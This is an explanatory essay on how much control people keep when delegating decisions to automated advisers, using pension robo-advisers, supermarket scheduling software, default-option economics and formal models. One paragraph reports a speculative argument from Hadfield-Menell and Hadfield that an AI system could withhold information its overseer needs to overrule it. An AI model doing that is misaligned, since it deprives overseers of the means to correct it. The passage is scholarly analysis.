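# Delegating decisions to automated advisers: how much control to keep when overriding them is costly

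## What automated advisers do and why overriding them has a cost

An automated adviser is software that recommends or makes decisions for a person or an organisation. It now draws up staff rosters, reorders stock, sets sales targets and invests pension savings. Much of this software comes with a right to override, which lets a person replace its decision with their own. Using that right takes time, effort and sometimes nerve, so people can have it for years and never use it. How much control they should keep depends a good deal on how hard the right is to use.

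Most of the evidence comes from two fields. One is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, price, evaluate or discipline work. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, published in 2025, found at least one algorithmic management tool in 90% of firms in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high figures partly to its broad definition, which covers any technology that fully or partly automates the traditional tasks of human managers, with or without AI, including a program that only allocates shifts.

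The other field is automated financial advice, in which a service called a robo-adviser recommends or manages an investment portfolio. According to an *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the service usually starts with an online questionnaire about the client's goals, income, time horizon and tolerance for risk, and builds a portfolio from the answers. Feng, Li and Liu (2025) write in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* that the software then monitors the market and rebalances the portfolio, selling some of what has risen and buying some of what has fallen to restore the target mix.

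### A saver and a shop manager

Two invented cases show what this looks like from the receiving end.

A 52-year-old saver keeps her pension with a robo-adviser. Five years ago she filled in its questionnaire, and the software chose a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Whenever a good year for shares raises them to about 68% of the mix, the software sells enough to bring them back to 60%. Since filling in the questionnaire, she has inherited a flat and decided to work until 70. She could now bear more risk, but the software has no record of either change.

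The manager of a small supermarket has software that each week forecasts sales, sets the number of staff on each shift and orders the stock. Next Saturday the council is closing the street outside, but the forecast is based on past Saturdays, when the street was open.

Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, studied store managers who override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) followed 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain whose managers could change the orders that a replenishment system advised.

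### Three arrangements

The same software can leave a person with very different amounts to do.

In some arrangements the adviser recommends and the person acts. The saver gets a message proposing a sale of shares, which goes ahead only if she approves it, and the shop manager gets a draft order that he has to send himself. In others the adviser acts unless someone stops it. The sale goes through on Friday if the saver has not objected, and the order leaves at six in the evening with or without the manager's changes. In still others the adviser acts alone. The saver then learns of the sale from her quarterly statement, and the manager learns of the order when the lorry arrives.

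Engineers have ranked machines on scales of this kind since the 1970s. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) matches points on the scale to current AI products. An ordinary chatbot gives an answer that the user can accept, edit or discard, while the agents that OpenAI and Google sell act without approval at each step. Some coding tools let the user switch between the two.

The value of a saver's right to change any of the adviser's decisions depends on the cost of using it, even if the contract always describes the right in the same words. Suppose her own mix of shares and bonds would be worth $400 more to her than the adviser's. The right is then worth $400 minus the cost of using it, or nothing if the cost is higher.

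- If the adviser only recommends, she has to log in and press a button either way. Entering a different figure adds perhaps $20 of trouble, and the right is worth $380.
- If the adviser acts unless stopped, doing nothing is free and objecting means noticing the message and dealing with it by Friday. Put that at $200, and the right is worth $200.
- If the adviser acts alone, she has to discover the sale, reverse it, and bear the dealing charges and any change in price since. At $450 she would be better off leaving it, and the right is worth nothing.

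The sums are made up, but the same pattern appears in real pensions. Many American workers can join or leave their employer's plan with one call to the provider. Choukhmane (2019), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, reported that about 50% of workers participate after a year when they must call to join, and more than 90% when the employer enrols them and they must call to leave. The call takes about the same effort in both cases, which differ in whether the worker or the employer acts first. Enrolment is a much simpler decision than running a portfolio, and the effect weakens with time. The published version, Choukhmane (2025), used data from over 100 US plans and a British panel and found only modest average gains in saving after three years.

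People do not necessarily do best where overriding is easiest. Zhu and Thain's team had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips with the help of an AI model that outperformed human traders. In one game the model proposed trades (the Advisor), in another it commented on the player's own proposals (the Coach), and in another it could trade on the player's behalf (the Delegate). Players preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by 44% to 19%. Yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised what the groups earned, because players with an Advisor or a Coach often altered or ignored good suggestions. The games were stylised, with clear payoffs that decisions involving a pension or a shop lack.

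### What checking and overriding cost

Before overriding, the saver or the manager has to find out whether there is a reason to. This checking cost is separate from the override cost, which is everything a person gives up in order to override. The override cost has four parts.

| | The saver | The shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking cost** | Reading the trade notice and asking whether her old answers still hold | Comparing the forecast with what he knows about Saturday |
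| **Override cost:** working out an alternative | Choosing a different split between shares and bonds | Deciding how many people a quiet Saturday needs, and which ones |
| carrying it out | Changing the target and paying any charges | Editing the forecast, remaking the roster, phoning staff |
| justifying it | Retaking the questionnaire to show that she can bear more risk | Explaining the change to his area manager |
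| taking the blame if it fails | Living with a loss that was her own doing | Answering for queues that the software's roster would have avoided |

Checking an automated adviser's recommendations can be difficult. The SEC warns that a robo-adviser may consider only limited information about a client, that clients often have to update this information themselves, and that some services offer technical support but no investment professional to ask. In the OECD's survey, 27% of the managers who used algorithmic tools said they could not follow the logic behind the software's decisions.

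It helps to separate the two costs because a person incurs the override cost only on the decisions they change, but the checking cost on every decision they look at, including those that turn out to be fine. Say the shop manager's order has 300 lines and each takes half a minute to check. Checking them all takes two and a half hours, while correcting three bad lines takes a few minutes, so a better edit button would save him almost no time. The override rate, the share of an adviser's decisions that people change, is also a poor guide on its own, because a rate of 1% could mean either that the orders are excellent or that people rarely check them.

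Working out an alternative can be the larger obstacle for savers. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as offering a 50% match on their savings. Further experiments pointed to two main causes: people put off the trouble of switching because they give extra weight to the present, and they find it mentally tiring to think through savings scenarios.

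Making a change often takes several small steps. Workday's 2026 guide to its scheduling software, *Forecast Labor Demand*, describes how a manager opens a report, picks the part of the organisation, goes to the forecast, edits it, generates new staffing figures, reviews and saves them, and then goes to another tab to generate the schedule. These steps are easy, but a manager will skip them when there is a queue at the till. A saver may also have to pay to make a change. The SEC tells investors to ask about penalties for withdrawing or transferring an account, and about the tax that selling their investments can trigger.

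The manager has a boss, so justification and blame weigh more on him. If a roster turns out badly, he can blame the software's forecast only if he left the roster unchanged. In the OECD's survey, 28% of the managers who used the tools were concerned about unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which was the most common concern. When nobody knows who will be blamed, it is safer for the manager to leave the software's decision alone.

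Choukhmane estimates that the cost of switching away from a pension default is about $250, while earlier studies arrived at thousands of dollars. Choukhmane's explanation for the gap is that a worker who fails to join a plan now can contribute more later, so waiting does little harm and even a small obstacle can explain why the worker doesn't join. But opt-out costs may not be the only reason people stay with a default. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, also list procrastination, inattention and anchoring (treating the default as a hint about the right answer). How much a default helps or harms people depends on which of these reasons applies. The $250 estimate is therefore a fair summary of how savers behave, but a less certain measure of how burdensome overriding the default is for them.

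### Delegation gain and preference mismatch

People accept these costs in return for the delegation gain, which is the benefit of the adviser's greater accuracy and of not having to decide. The saver gets disciplined rebalancing for a low fee without spending her Sundays on it. The shop manager gets a forecast for every product and every hour. In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers thought that algorithmic tools had improved their decisions, though this is their impression, not a measure of results.

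The preference mismatch, which is the difference between what the adviser pursues and what the person it decides for wants, counts against the gain. For the saver, part of the mismatch comes from outdated information, and part may come from the provider. Feng and colleagues note that robo-advisers' portfolios often favour the provider's own funds, which earn it further fees.

The supermarket study shows a more innocent mismatch. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, against the advice of a system designed to minimise costs. Product characteristics, including shelf space and case size relative to average demand, explained much of the pattern. The managers may have been serving their own interests, or they may have been accounting for something the system left out, such as the labour of unpacking deliveries on the busiest day of the week.

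A mismatch can arise even when nobody is careless or greedy. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the objective that designers give an AI system with a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, because people cannot foresee them all, drafting takes effort, and some things that matter are hard to describe or verify. Objectives have gaps for much the same reasons, and the paper calls the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, a roster program can count wages and sales, but it is harder to include whether the new cashier learned anything on Saturday. Whether the gain from using the program outweighs the mismatch, given the cost of checking and overriding it, has to be calculated separately.

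### Formal and real control

Economists studied the gap between holding a right and using it long before the question involved software. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. These can be called, more plainly, formal control and real control.

Their model has a principal, such as a company's head, and an agent who looks for projects on her behalf. At the outset all projects look alike to both of them, and some are bad enough that choosing blind is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and a higher probability takes more effort. If the principal learns, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent learns, he proposes *his* favourite,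 which on average is worth α*B* to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal, since she has nothing better to put in its place. Her expected payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − the cost of her effort.

The agent thus has real control with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although he has no right to decide anything.

In the model, each extra unit of checking, *E*, is worth (1 − α*e*) × *B* to the principal. If *B* is 100 and α is 0.8, that return is 60 with an agent who learns the answer half the time and 24 with one who learns it 95% of the time. So the better the adviser, the less the principal gains from checking, and a sensible principal checks less and accepts more. She still has the right to override the adviser, and may be correct not to use it, but the adviser now settles most of the decisions.

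Two other conditions have the same effect. A principal with too many agents to supervise, like the manager with 300 order lines, has less attention for each and ends up endorsing many proposals that do not suit her. A principal who is short of time, like the saver with a Friday deadline, investigates briefly or not at all.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a case similar to an adviser that acts unless stopped. Under what they call contingent delegation, the agent acts without approval, and the principal can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the stakes exceed that cost. If reversal costs a saver $250, she will reverse a mismatch that costs her $1,000 but accept one that costs her $100. Her formal control therefore protects her against large errors but not small ones, even if there are many of them.

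Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the distinction to AI in 2018, treating the human as the principal and the machine as the agent. They were interested in a further result of the 1997 model, that an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding things out. A principal can therefore get more out of him by staying uninformed, because she then cannot credibly threaten to interfere. Applied to AI, this would mean that a system's behaviour depends on its estimate of what its human overseer knows, and that it could have a reason to withhold the information she needs to overrule it. They called this part of their argument speculative and limited it to systems that can strategically resist human control. A program that rebalances a pension works just as well after the saver overrules it. The other half of the model, in which an uninformed person approves what she cannot judge,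 does not depend on the machine being able to resist, so it applies directly to the saver and the shop manager.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes another way managers can lose real control. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even where a manager signs off every decision. The vendor has already fixed some of the system's priorities in training, and the organisation that buys it can adjust its instructions but cannot undo that training. Managers remain responsible for the decisions, even though someone else has set the range of options. If the system shows the shop manager three rosters, for example, he can choose freely among them, but the one he would have drawn up himself may not be among them.

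### Three views on who should hold control

There are three main answers to who should have the last word. One is to let whoever decides better, the person or the adviser, make the decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues along these lines that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even when the adviser's aims differ moderately from the user's. Another is to keep a person who can override the adviser, on the grounds that advisers miss things and someone has to answer for the outcome. Some laws already give people a right to human review. The third is to limit in advance which actions the adviser may take without asking. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) finds that looser limits let the system respond to circumstances but allow more damage when its aims differ from the user's.

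## When handing over a decision leaves a person better off

A person who hands over a decision trades her own mistakes and effort for the adviser's mistakes and the cost of catching and correcting them. A small model with invented numbers adds these up and illustrates how much the result depends on the override cost.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose one mix of shares and bonds would suit the saver best, and the adviser's mix misses it by *m* steps of five percentage points. Her loss is *m*². If 70% in shares is best for her and the adviser holds 60%, *m* is 2 and her loss is 4. Because the miss is squared, small misses hardly matter, while doubling a miss quadruples the loss.

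She could run the pension herself instead. Her choice would also fall short of the best one, with an expected loss of *v*, and making it would take effort *c*, so her total expected loss from deciding alone is *v* + *c*.

If she delegates, she can still override the adviser's choice. Overriding adds a loss of *k* to the usual error of her own choice, *v*, for a total loss of *v* + *k*. She overrides only when this is less than *m*², the loss from accepting the adviser's choice, so her loss on each decision is the smaller of the two.

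Now let *v* be 4, which means that her own choices are typically about ten percentage points out, and let *c* be 2. Deciding alone then costs 6. Let the adviser's miss be equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to 5. The average cost of delegating is

(*v* + *k*) − (2/15) × (*v* + *k*)^1.5

for any *k* up to 21, beyond which she never overrides. The first term is what she would pay if she overrode every time. The second is what she saves by accepting the adviser's choice when it is close enough.

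| Override cost *k* | She overrides misses larger than | Override rate | Expected cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 steps | 60% | 2.93 |
| 5 | 3 steps | 40% | 5.40 |
| 12 | 4 steps | 20% | 7.47 |
| 21 | 5 steps | 0% | 8.33 |

Delegating leaves a person better off than deciding alone in the top two rows and worse off in the bottom two. The two options are equally good near *k* = 6.6.

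A low override rate is no evidence that an adviser is a good fit unless overriding is cheap. The adviser is the same in every row, and the override rate falls from 60% to zero only because overriding gets more expensive. The saver is worst off when she overrides least. An adviser that never missed by more than two steps would also have an override rate of zero, even if overriding were free, but it would cost her only 1.33.

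*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It models officials who have a limited number of overrides, such as caseworkers who can depart from a score that ranks homeless people for help. For a broad family of distributions, the rate at which they use their overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of possible gains, not on its average or scale. If every override became ten times as valuable, a caseworker would still make the same number, in the same cases. The rate therefore does not show how much is at stake in the cases the caseworker does not override.

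### When delegating cannot hurt, and when it can

As long as the saver can see the size of the adviser's miss at no cost, no decision costs her more than *v* + *k*. If *k* is no greater than *c*, deciding alone would cost her at least that much, so delegating never leaves her worse off, however bad the adviser is. At *k* = 2, the adviser in the example costs her 4.04 on average, and one that missed wildly every time would cost her 6, the same as having no adviser.

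The condition is harder to meet than it looks because overriding includes working out an alternative, which is most of the effort of deciding alone. So *k* stays below *c* only if the software makes the rest of the job easier. That may be true for a saver who changes one number and lets the software place the trades, but it is less likely for the shop manager, who also has to answer for the change.

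Suppose now that the misses are not random, because the adviser's maker profits from pulling choices in one direction, for instance towards its own funds, and knows how large a miss the saver will tolerate. The maker will move her portfolio until *m*² equals *v* + *k*, where she is only just willing to leave it alone. She then never overrides and loses *v* + *k* on every decision, so delegating leaves her better off only when *k* is below *c*. At *k* = 5 she loses 9, compared with 5.40 when the misses are random, and 50% more than if she decided alone.

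Making overrides slightly easier, through a small cut in *k*, helps the saver on every decision when the maker steers, because the maker has to steer less to keep her from objecting. When misses are random, the same cut helps her only on the decisions she overrides, 40% of the total at *k* = 5. So if a provider is steering, improving the override button helps clients even if hardly anyone uses it. Real providers know less about their clients' patience than the maker does here. Limiting in advance what the adviser may do would also contain the loss.

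### Adding a cost of checking

Usually the saver can't spot a miss without checking, so every delegated decision also carries the cost of a check. At *k* = 5, delegating costs 5.40 plus the cost of a check, while deciding alone costs 6. Checked delegation is therefore better only if a check costs less than 0.6, under a third of the effort of making the decision herself. Delegating without checking costs 8.33, because she bears every miss in full, so with this adviser she should keep the decision if a check costs more than 0.6. The condition that guarantees delegating never hurts also becomes stricter, since *k* plus the cost of a check must now be no greater than *c*.

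### What the economics of defaults adds

Economists have studied a close relative of this problem in workplace pensions. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, asked when an employer should set a default savings rate and when it should make new employees choose for themselves. Their model has the same squared loss, but the loss recurs in every period until the worker acts. The hassle of acting also varies, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet week. A worker's expected total loss is

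average hassle when she acts + loss per period × (chance of waiting ÷ chance of acting).

In their illustrations, Carroll and colleagues use a range of hassle from 0.25 to 1.75. If everyone has to choose at once, the hassle averages 1. A worker who instead acts only when the hassle is below 1 has a 50% chance of acting in any given period. Her hassle then averages 0.625, but she also bears an average of one period's loss before she acts.

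Whether she gains by waiting depends on why she waits. If she gives the future its full weight, she will use this cut-off when the default costs her about 0.19 per period. Her total cost is 0.81, so waiting is sensible. If she gives future costs only half their weight, she will use the same cut-off when the default costs her 0.69 per period. Her total cost is 1.31, and she would have been better off if her employer had made her choose on her first day. An observer who saw only how long the two workers waited could not tell which worker was which.

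Procrastination does most harm to people whose mismatch with the default is moderate, because people close to the default lose little by staying and people far from it leave at once. The same pattern appears in the saver example. If overriding costs her 5 but she behaves as if it cost 12, she leaves uncorrected misses of between three and four steps that she ought to correct. Her expected cost rises from 5.40 to 6.07, which is slightly more than if she decided alone.

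Carroll and colleagues conclude that a default in the middle of the range works best when people want similar things and procrastinate little. Making people choose works best when they want different things and procrastinate a lot. When they want different things but procrastinate only mildly, the best default can be near one end of the range, because it prompts the people it suits least to act immediately.

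One study used data from a US financial services company. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only about 5% failed to do so. After that, employees who wanted to join had to phone. Three months after being hired, employees under the old system were 28 percentage points more likely to have enrolled. They had also chosen savings rates that the later group took about thirty months to reach. Because the change also replaced a paper form with a phone call, the study can't fully separate the effect of requiring a choice from the effect of the form.

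Making people choose helps only if they choose well, which in the saver's model means that *v* is small. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save. Workers in an earlier survey put their ideal savings rate at 14% of pay on average, close to what many experts would recommend. Carroll and colleagues think workers are much less likely to choose well when investing the money, because they often treat the default as advice, so for that decision they favour a well-chosen default. The case for letting an adviser pick the saver's portfolio is therefore stronger than the case for letting it pick her savings rate. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) proves that in the extreme case where people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, imposing the single best option on everyone does at least as well as letting them choose.

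In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein proposed the well-known rule of thumb that the best default is the one that the fewest people leave. The rule compares different defaults at the same override cost. The table above compares different override costs with the same adviser, so the rule is consistent with the table's finding that the saver is worst off when she overrides least. An employer who lowers the opt-out rate by choosing a better default usually helps people, but lowering it by adding paperwork doesn't help them.

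Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, explain when the rule works. If opt-out costs are small and people's ideal savings rates are spread smoothly, those who stay with the default lose, on average, about a third of what opting out would have cost them, so each person who stays is better off. If people act as if opting out were more than three times as costly as it is, the average loss from staying exceeds the true cost of leaving, and the rule reverses. Their analysis includes the effort of carrying out a choice but not the effort of working out what one wants. Blumenstock and colleagues found in Afghanistan that this mental effort was a main reason people stayed with a default, so the rule is less well supported for a saver who doesn't know which portfolio she wants.

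Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that the best policy can depend on how much of the apparent override cost is a real burden. Making everyone choose is the worst option if most of the cost is real, but the best if hardly any of it is because people were not paying attention. In pension data from one US firm, the dividing line was 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. If the real cost is higher, the employer should choose the default that the fewest people leave. Goldin and Reck doubt that anyone could devise a convincing test of how much of the cost is real. They add that the case for making people choose weakens if those who choose make mistakes.

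### Accepting a less accurate adviser

The saver tolerates some misses because correcting them isn't worth the trouble. The same reasoning applies to decisions that are simply right or wrong. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the condition under which a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working out their own:

adviser's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ stakes

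The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the shop manager would get an order line right 90% of the time. A right answer earns him 6, a wrong one loses him 4, and working it out takes effort worth 1. Effort divided by stakes is 1/10, so he accepts any adviser that is right at least 80% of the time, 10 percentage points below his own rate. If the stakes were ten times higher, the adviser would have to be right at least 89% of the time.

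Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, though the manager loses nothing by it. With an adviser that is right 85% of the time, he gives up 0.5 in expected results and saves 1 in effort. The worse results hurt anyone who wants correct orders but does not share his effort, such as his employer. Better training or clearer explanations won't remove the problem, because he already knows how accurate he and the adviser are. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves, equal to the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. The manager's bonus would be about 1.11.

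In a test of bonuses, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion beside each one. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had solved the photograph themselves. A third group also earned 3p, plus 6p for solving the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
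|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but overall accuracy changed by only about a percentage point either way. The targeted bonus helped where people could improve on the AI's answers, but it also made the task more tiring, and people finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 with no bonus, so an employer who cares about output might not want the targeted bonus. When every photograph carried a bonus, people often chose to solve a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the extra 3p.

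### Doing, checking and trusting

The shop manager can make a decision himself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and trust the result. In this example, he has the same override cost as the saver, 5, and the same checking cost, 1, and his company bears the errors but not his effort. He still dislikes errors as much as the saver does, so he picks the option with the lowest total of errors and effort. The table shows which option he picks as the software improves.

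| Largest possible miss | Manager's best option | His total cost | Error the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Do it himself | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 4.3 steps | Delegate and check | 5.81 | 3.30 |
| 4 steps | Delegate and trust | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 3 steps | Delegate and trust | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Each improvement in the software makes the manager better off. But when the software's largest miss falls from 4.3 steps to 4, he stops checking, and the company's errors rise by more than half. Those errors fall below their earlier level only once the software is much better.

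Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker chooses how much of the work to delegate and how much effort to put into checking it, and the best choice is always one of these three options. The worker switches abruptly between them because the payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all.

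In one example, an AI succeeds at a task 65% of the time and a worker succeeds 75% of the time. The worker values success at 14 more than failure, so delegating without checking lowers the expected value of the result by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will therefore do the task by hand if the effort is worth 1.3, and delegate all of it if the effort is worth 1.5. The employer values success at 26 more than failure and gives the worker's effort only 30% weight. When the worker delegates to avoid effort worth 1.5, the employer loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 in expected results and saves 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45 in effort.

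If the AI's success rate rises to 66%, the first worker loses only 1.26 by delegating, and so delegates as well. The one-percentage-point improvement in the AI leaves the employer worse off by nearly 2. People who are good at catching errors keep checking, so the employer gains from both the AI and their corrections. In this model, the ability to check matters more than the ability to do the task quickly.

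It is uncertain how far this applies to real workplaces. Huang and colleagues show that the jump to full delegation becomes gradual if each further increase in delegation carries a larger penalty, although people who are weak at checking the AI's work still delegate too much. They also fit the model to one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings, counting a case as correct only if all 14 diagnoses matched those of experts. Out of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI's help got 15, in about a third less time. In the model's terms, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. These results fit the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, not a test.

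They also consider paying workers for checking when an employer can observe it. The payment makes checked delegation more common, though how much it helps depends on how well the worker finds errors.

### Advice that replaces people's own inquiries

An adviser can also make decisions worse even when all the information it gives is true. In the models above, the person's own knowledge is the same with or without an adviser. In practice, people often decide how much to find out after hearing the advice. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study what happens when finding out more is costly.

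In their main example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient. The patient has a mild condition (probability 30%, treatment worth 1), a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%, worth −3) or a severe condition (10%, worth 3). No treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the clinician finds it worthwhile to run tests. The decisions are then worth 0.364 on average and the tests cost 0.244, leaving the clinician with 0.120.

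The clinician now gets an AI that identifies severe cases perfectly and reports nothing else. If it flags a severe case, the clinician treats the patient. If it doesn't, the chance that treatment would be harmful rises to two thirds, so the clinician stops testing and treats none of the unflagged patients. Decisions are now worth 0.300, about 17.6% less than before, because patients with the mild condition no longer get treatment that would have helped them. But the clinician is better off, with 0.300 instead of 0.120, because there is no longer any cost of testing.

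The AI therefore helped if the clinician's effort in testing counts fully, but did harm if only the patient's treatment counts. When the person who decides also lives with the result, as the saver does, giving up some accuracy to save effort can be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues show that advice never leaves the person who gathers the information worse off overall under the measure of effort used in this example, but it can under another measure.

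The harm to decision quality requires at least three possible situations, not just two such as severe or not severe, because the advice has to settle one question while leaving open another that the person then stops investigating. Whenever harmful advice is possible, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it. Making advice easier to understand can also lower quality, since people may then rely on it and stop looking further. These are mathematical proofs that such effects are possible, without an estimate of how often they occur. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations record both people's final decisions and whether they still run tests and look up records after receiving advice.

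### What the model leaves out

The saver's model includes only her own costs. Many delegated decisions affect other people, and the examples of the manager's company and the clinician's patients show how much the results can differ. Likewise, a shop manager who accepts a poor roster avoids an argument, but the cashiers have to work the shifts.

The model also leaves out any value in deciding for oneself. If the saver valued making the choice at 1.5, deciding alone would cost her 4.5. Delegating at *k* = 5 would cost her 4.76, even if each override gave her the same value, so she would do better to decide alone. The case for keeping a person who can override the adviser depends partly on whether people do value deciding for themselves and how much weight that deserves.

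Finally, nothing in the model changes over time. Her own error *v* stays at 4 however long the adviser has been deciding for her, although people can lose skills they no longer practise. The adviser's misses are also independent, whereas real errors may come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found in records of AI coding agents that models in which past incidents affect the risk of new ones predicted failures better than models without this effect. When past incidents affect risk, the right amount of checking is higher after a recent error and lower after a quiet spell. Yan and colleagues also include a cost for each handover between person and machine, which gives people a reason not to switch back and forth at every sign of trouble.

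## The case for letting the better decider decide

People who hold this view value control as a means to good outcomes. A saver wants enough to live on in old age, and a shopkeeper wants stock that sells and little waste. On this view, whoever gets closer to those results should decide, and a right to override is worth having only where it improves decisions. Where it makes them worse, it harms the people it is meant to protect, such as a patient whose doctor overrules a correct automated diagnosis.

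The argument began in psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were clearly more accurate in only a small minority.

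Economists took up the question when machine learning made predictions easier to produce. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime without jailing more people before trial. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb split a decision into prediction (how likely each outcome is) and judgement (how much each outcome matters), and software has mostly taken over the prediction.

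### Trusting an adviser with everything or with one thing

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* sets demanding conditions for letting an adviser decide everything. It compares the adviser with the person on three counts: how accurate the adviser's beliefs are, how closely its aims match hers, and its reach, meaning the options open to it.

If the adviser has exactly the same aims as the saver, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she trusts its estimates completely. This means that if she learns that it expects a fund to return at least 5%, she must then expect at least 5% herself, and the same must hold for every other quantity and figure. If its aims may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning what the adviser believes and wants, the adviser must prefer that option too.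 The paper calls this near-perfect alignment. The condition is this strict because "every possible decision" includes the choice between any two options that she and the adviser would rank differently.

Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a wholesaler offers the shop manager batches of yoghurt close to their sell-by date. A batch that sells earns $100 and a batch that doesn't loses $100. There are three equally common kinds of batch, which the manager can't tell apart. He buys them all because a batch makes $10 on average. The software can tell them apart, but its designers made it count each dollar of waste as two, so it buys a batch only when the chance of a sale is above two thirds.

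| Chance that the batch sells | Average profit if bought | Manager | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $80 | Buys | Buys |
| 60% | $20 | Buys | Refuses |
| 15% | −$70 | Buys | Refuses |
| **Average profit per offer** | | **$10** | **$27** |

The software turns down a third of the offers when the manager would accept them if he had the software's information, yet he still earns $17 more per offer by letting it decide. Software with the same information and his own aims would earn $33 per offer, so the mismatch in aims costs him about $7. A mismatch reduces his earnings only when it changes a decision, so the designers could have made the software count waste eight times over without costing him any more, because it would still buy the same batches.

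Suppose the wholesaler also offers a familiar brand, which the manager already knows sells 60% of the time. He would buy it and make $20 a batch, while the software would refuse every batch and make nothing. He should therefore delegate the unfamiliar batches and decide on the familiar brand himself. If he had to delegate both or neither, delegating both would make more money as long as the familiar brand made up less than about 45% of the offers. The paper's test for delegating in advance is the same comparison between the expected results of delegating and not delegating, over the mix of problems likely to come up. An adviser that passes this test can fail it later if the mix changes, even if the software stays the same.

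Reach, the set of options a decider has access to, can also change the result. In one of the paper's examples, two people have the same beliefs and aims, and both open a box only if they expect to gain by it. One has access to three boxes and the other to those three plus two better ones. The average payoff per box is 0.67 for the first person and 1.90 for the second, so the first would do better to let the second decide for any fee below 1.23. But greater reach can also hurt, since some of an adviser's extra options may be very bad.

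A person rarely knows an adviser's accuracy or aims in advance. The paper suggests learning by trial whether to delegate, sometimes deciding alone, sometimes delegating, and moving towards whichever works better. This suits the shop manager, who can experiment with 300 order lines a week and soon sees what sold. It works badly for the saver, because she has only one pension and may wait twenty years to learn whether 60% in shares was right.

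### When adding a person makes decisions worse

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that keeping a person in charge of the final choice as a safeguard can lower the quality of an organisation's decisions. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Reports with scores above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides on the rest. The worker may know things that the algorithm doesn't, but may also be less willing to start an investigation than the agency would like, because investigations take effort.

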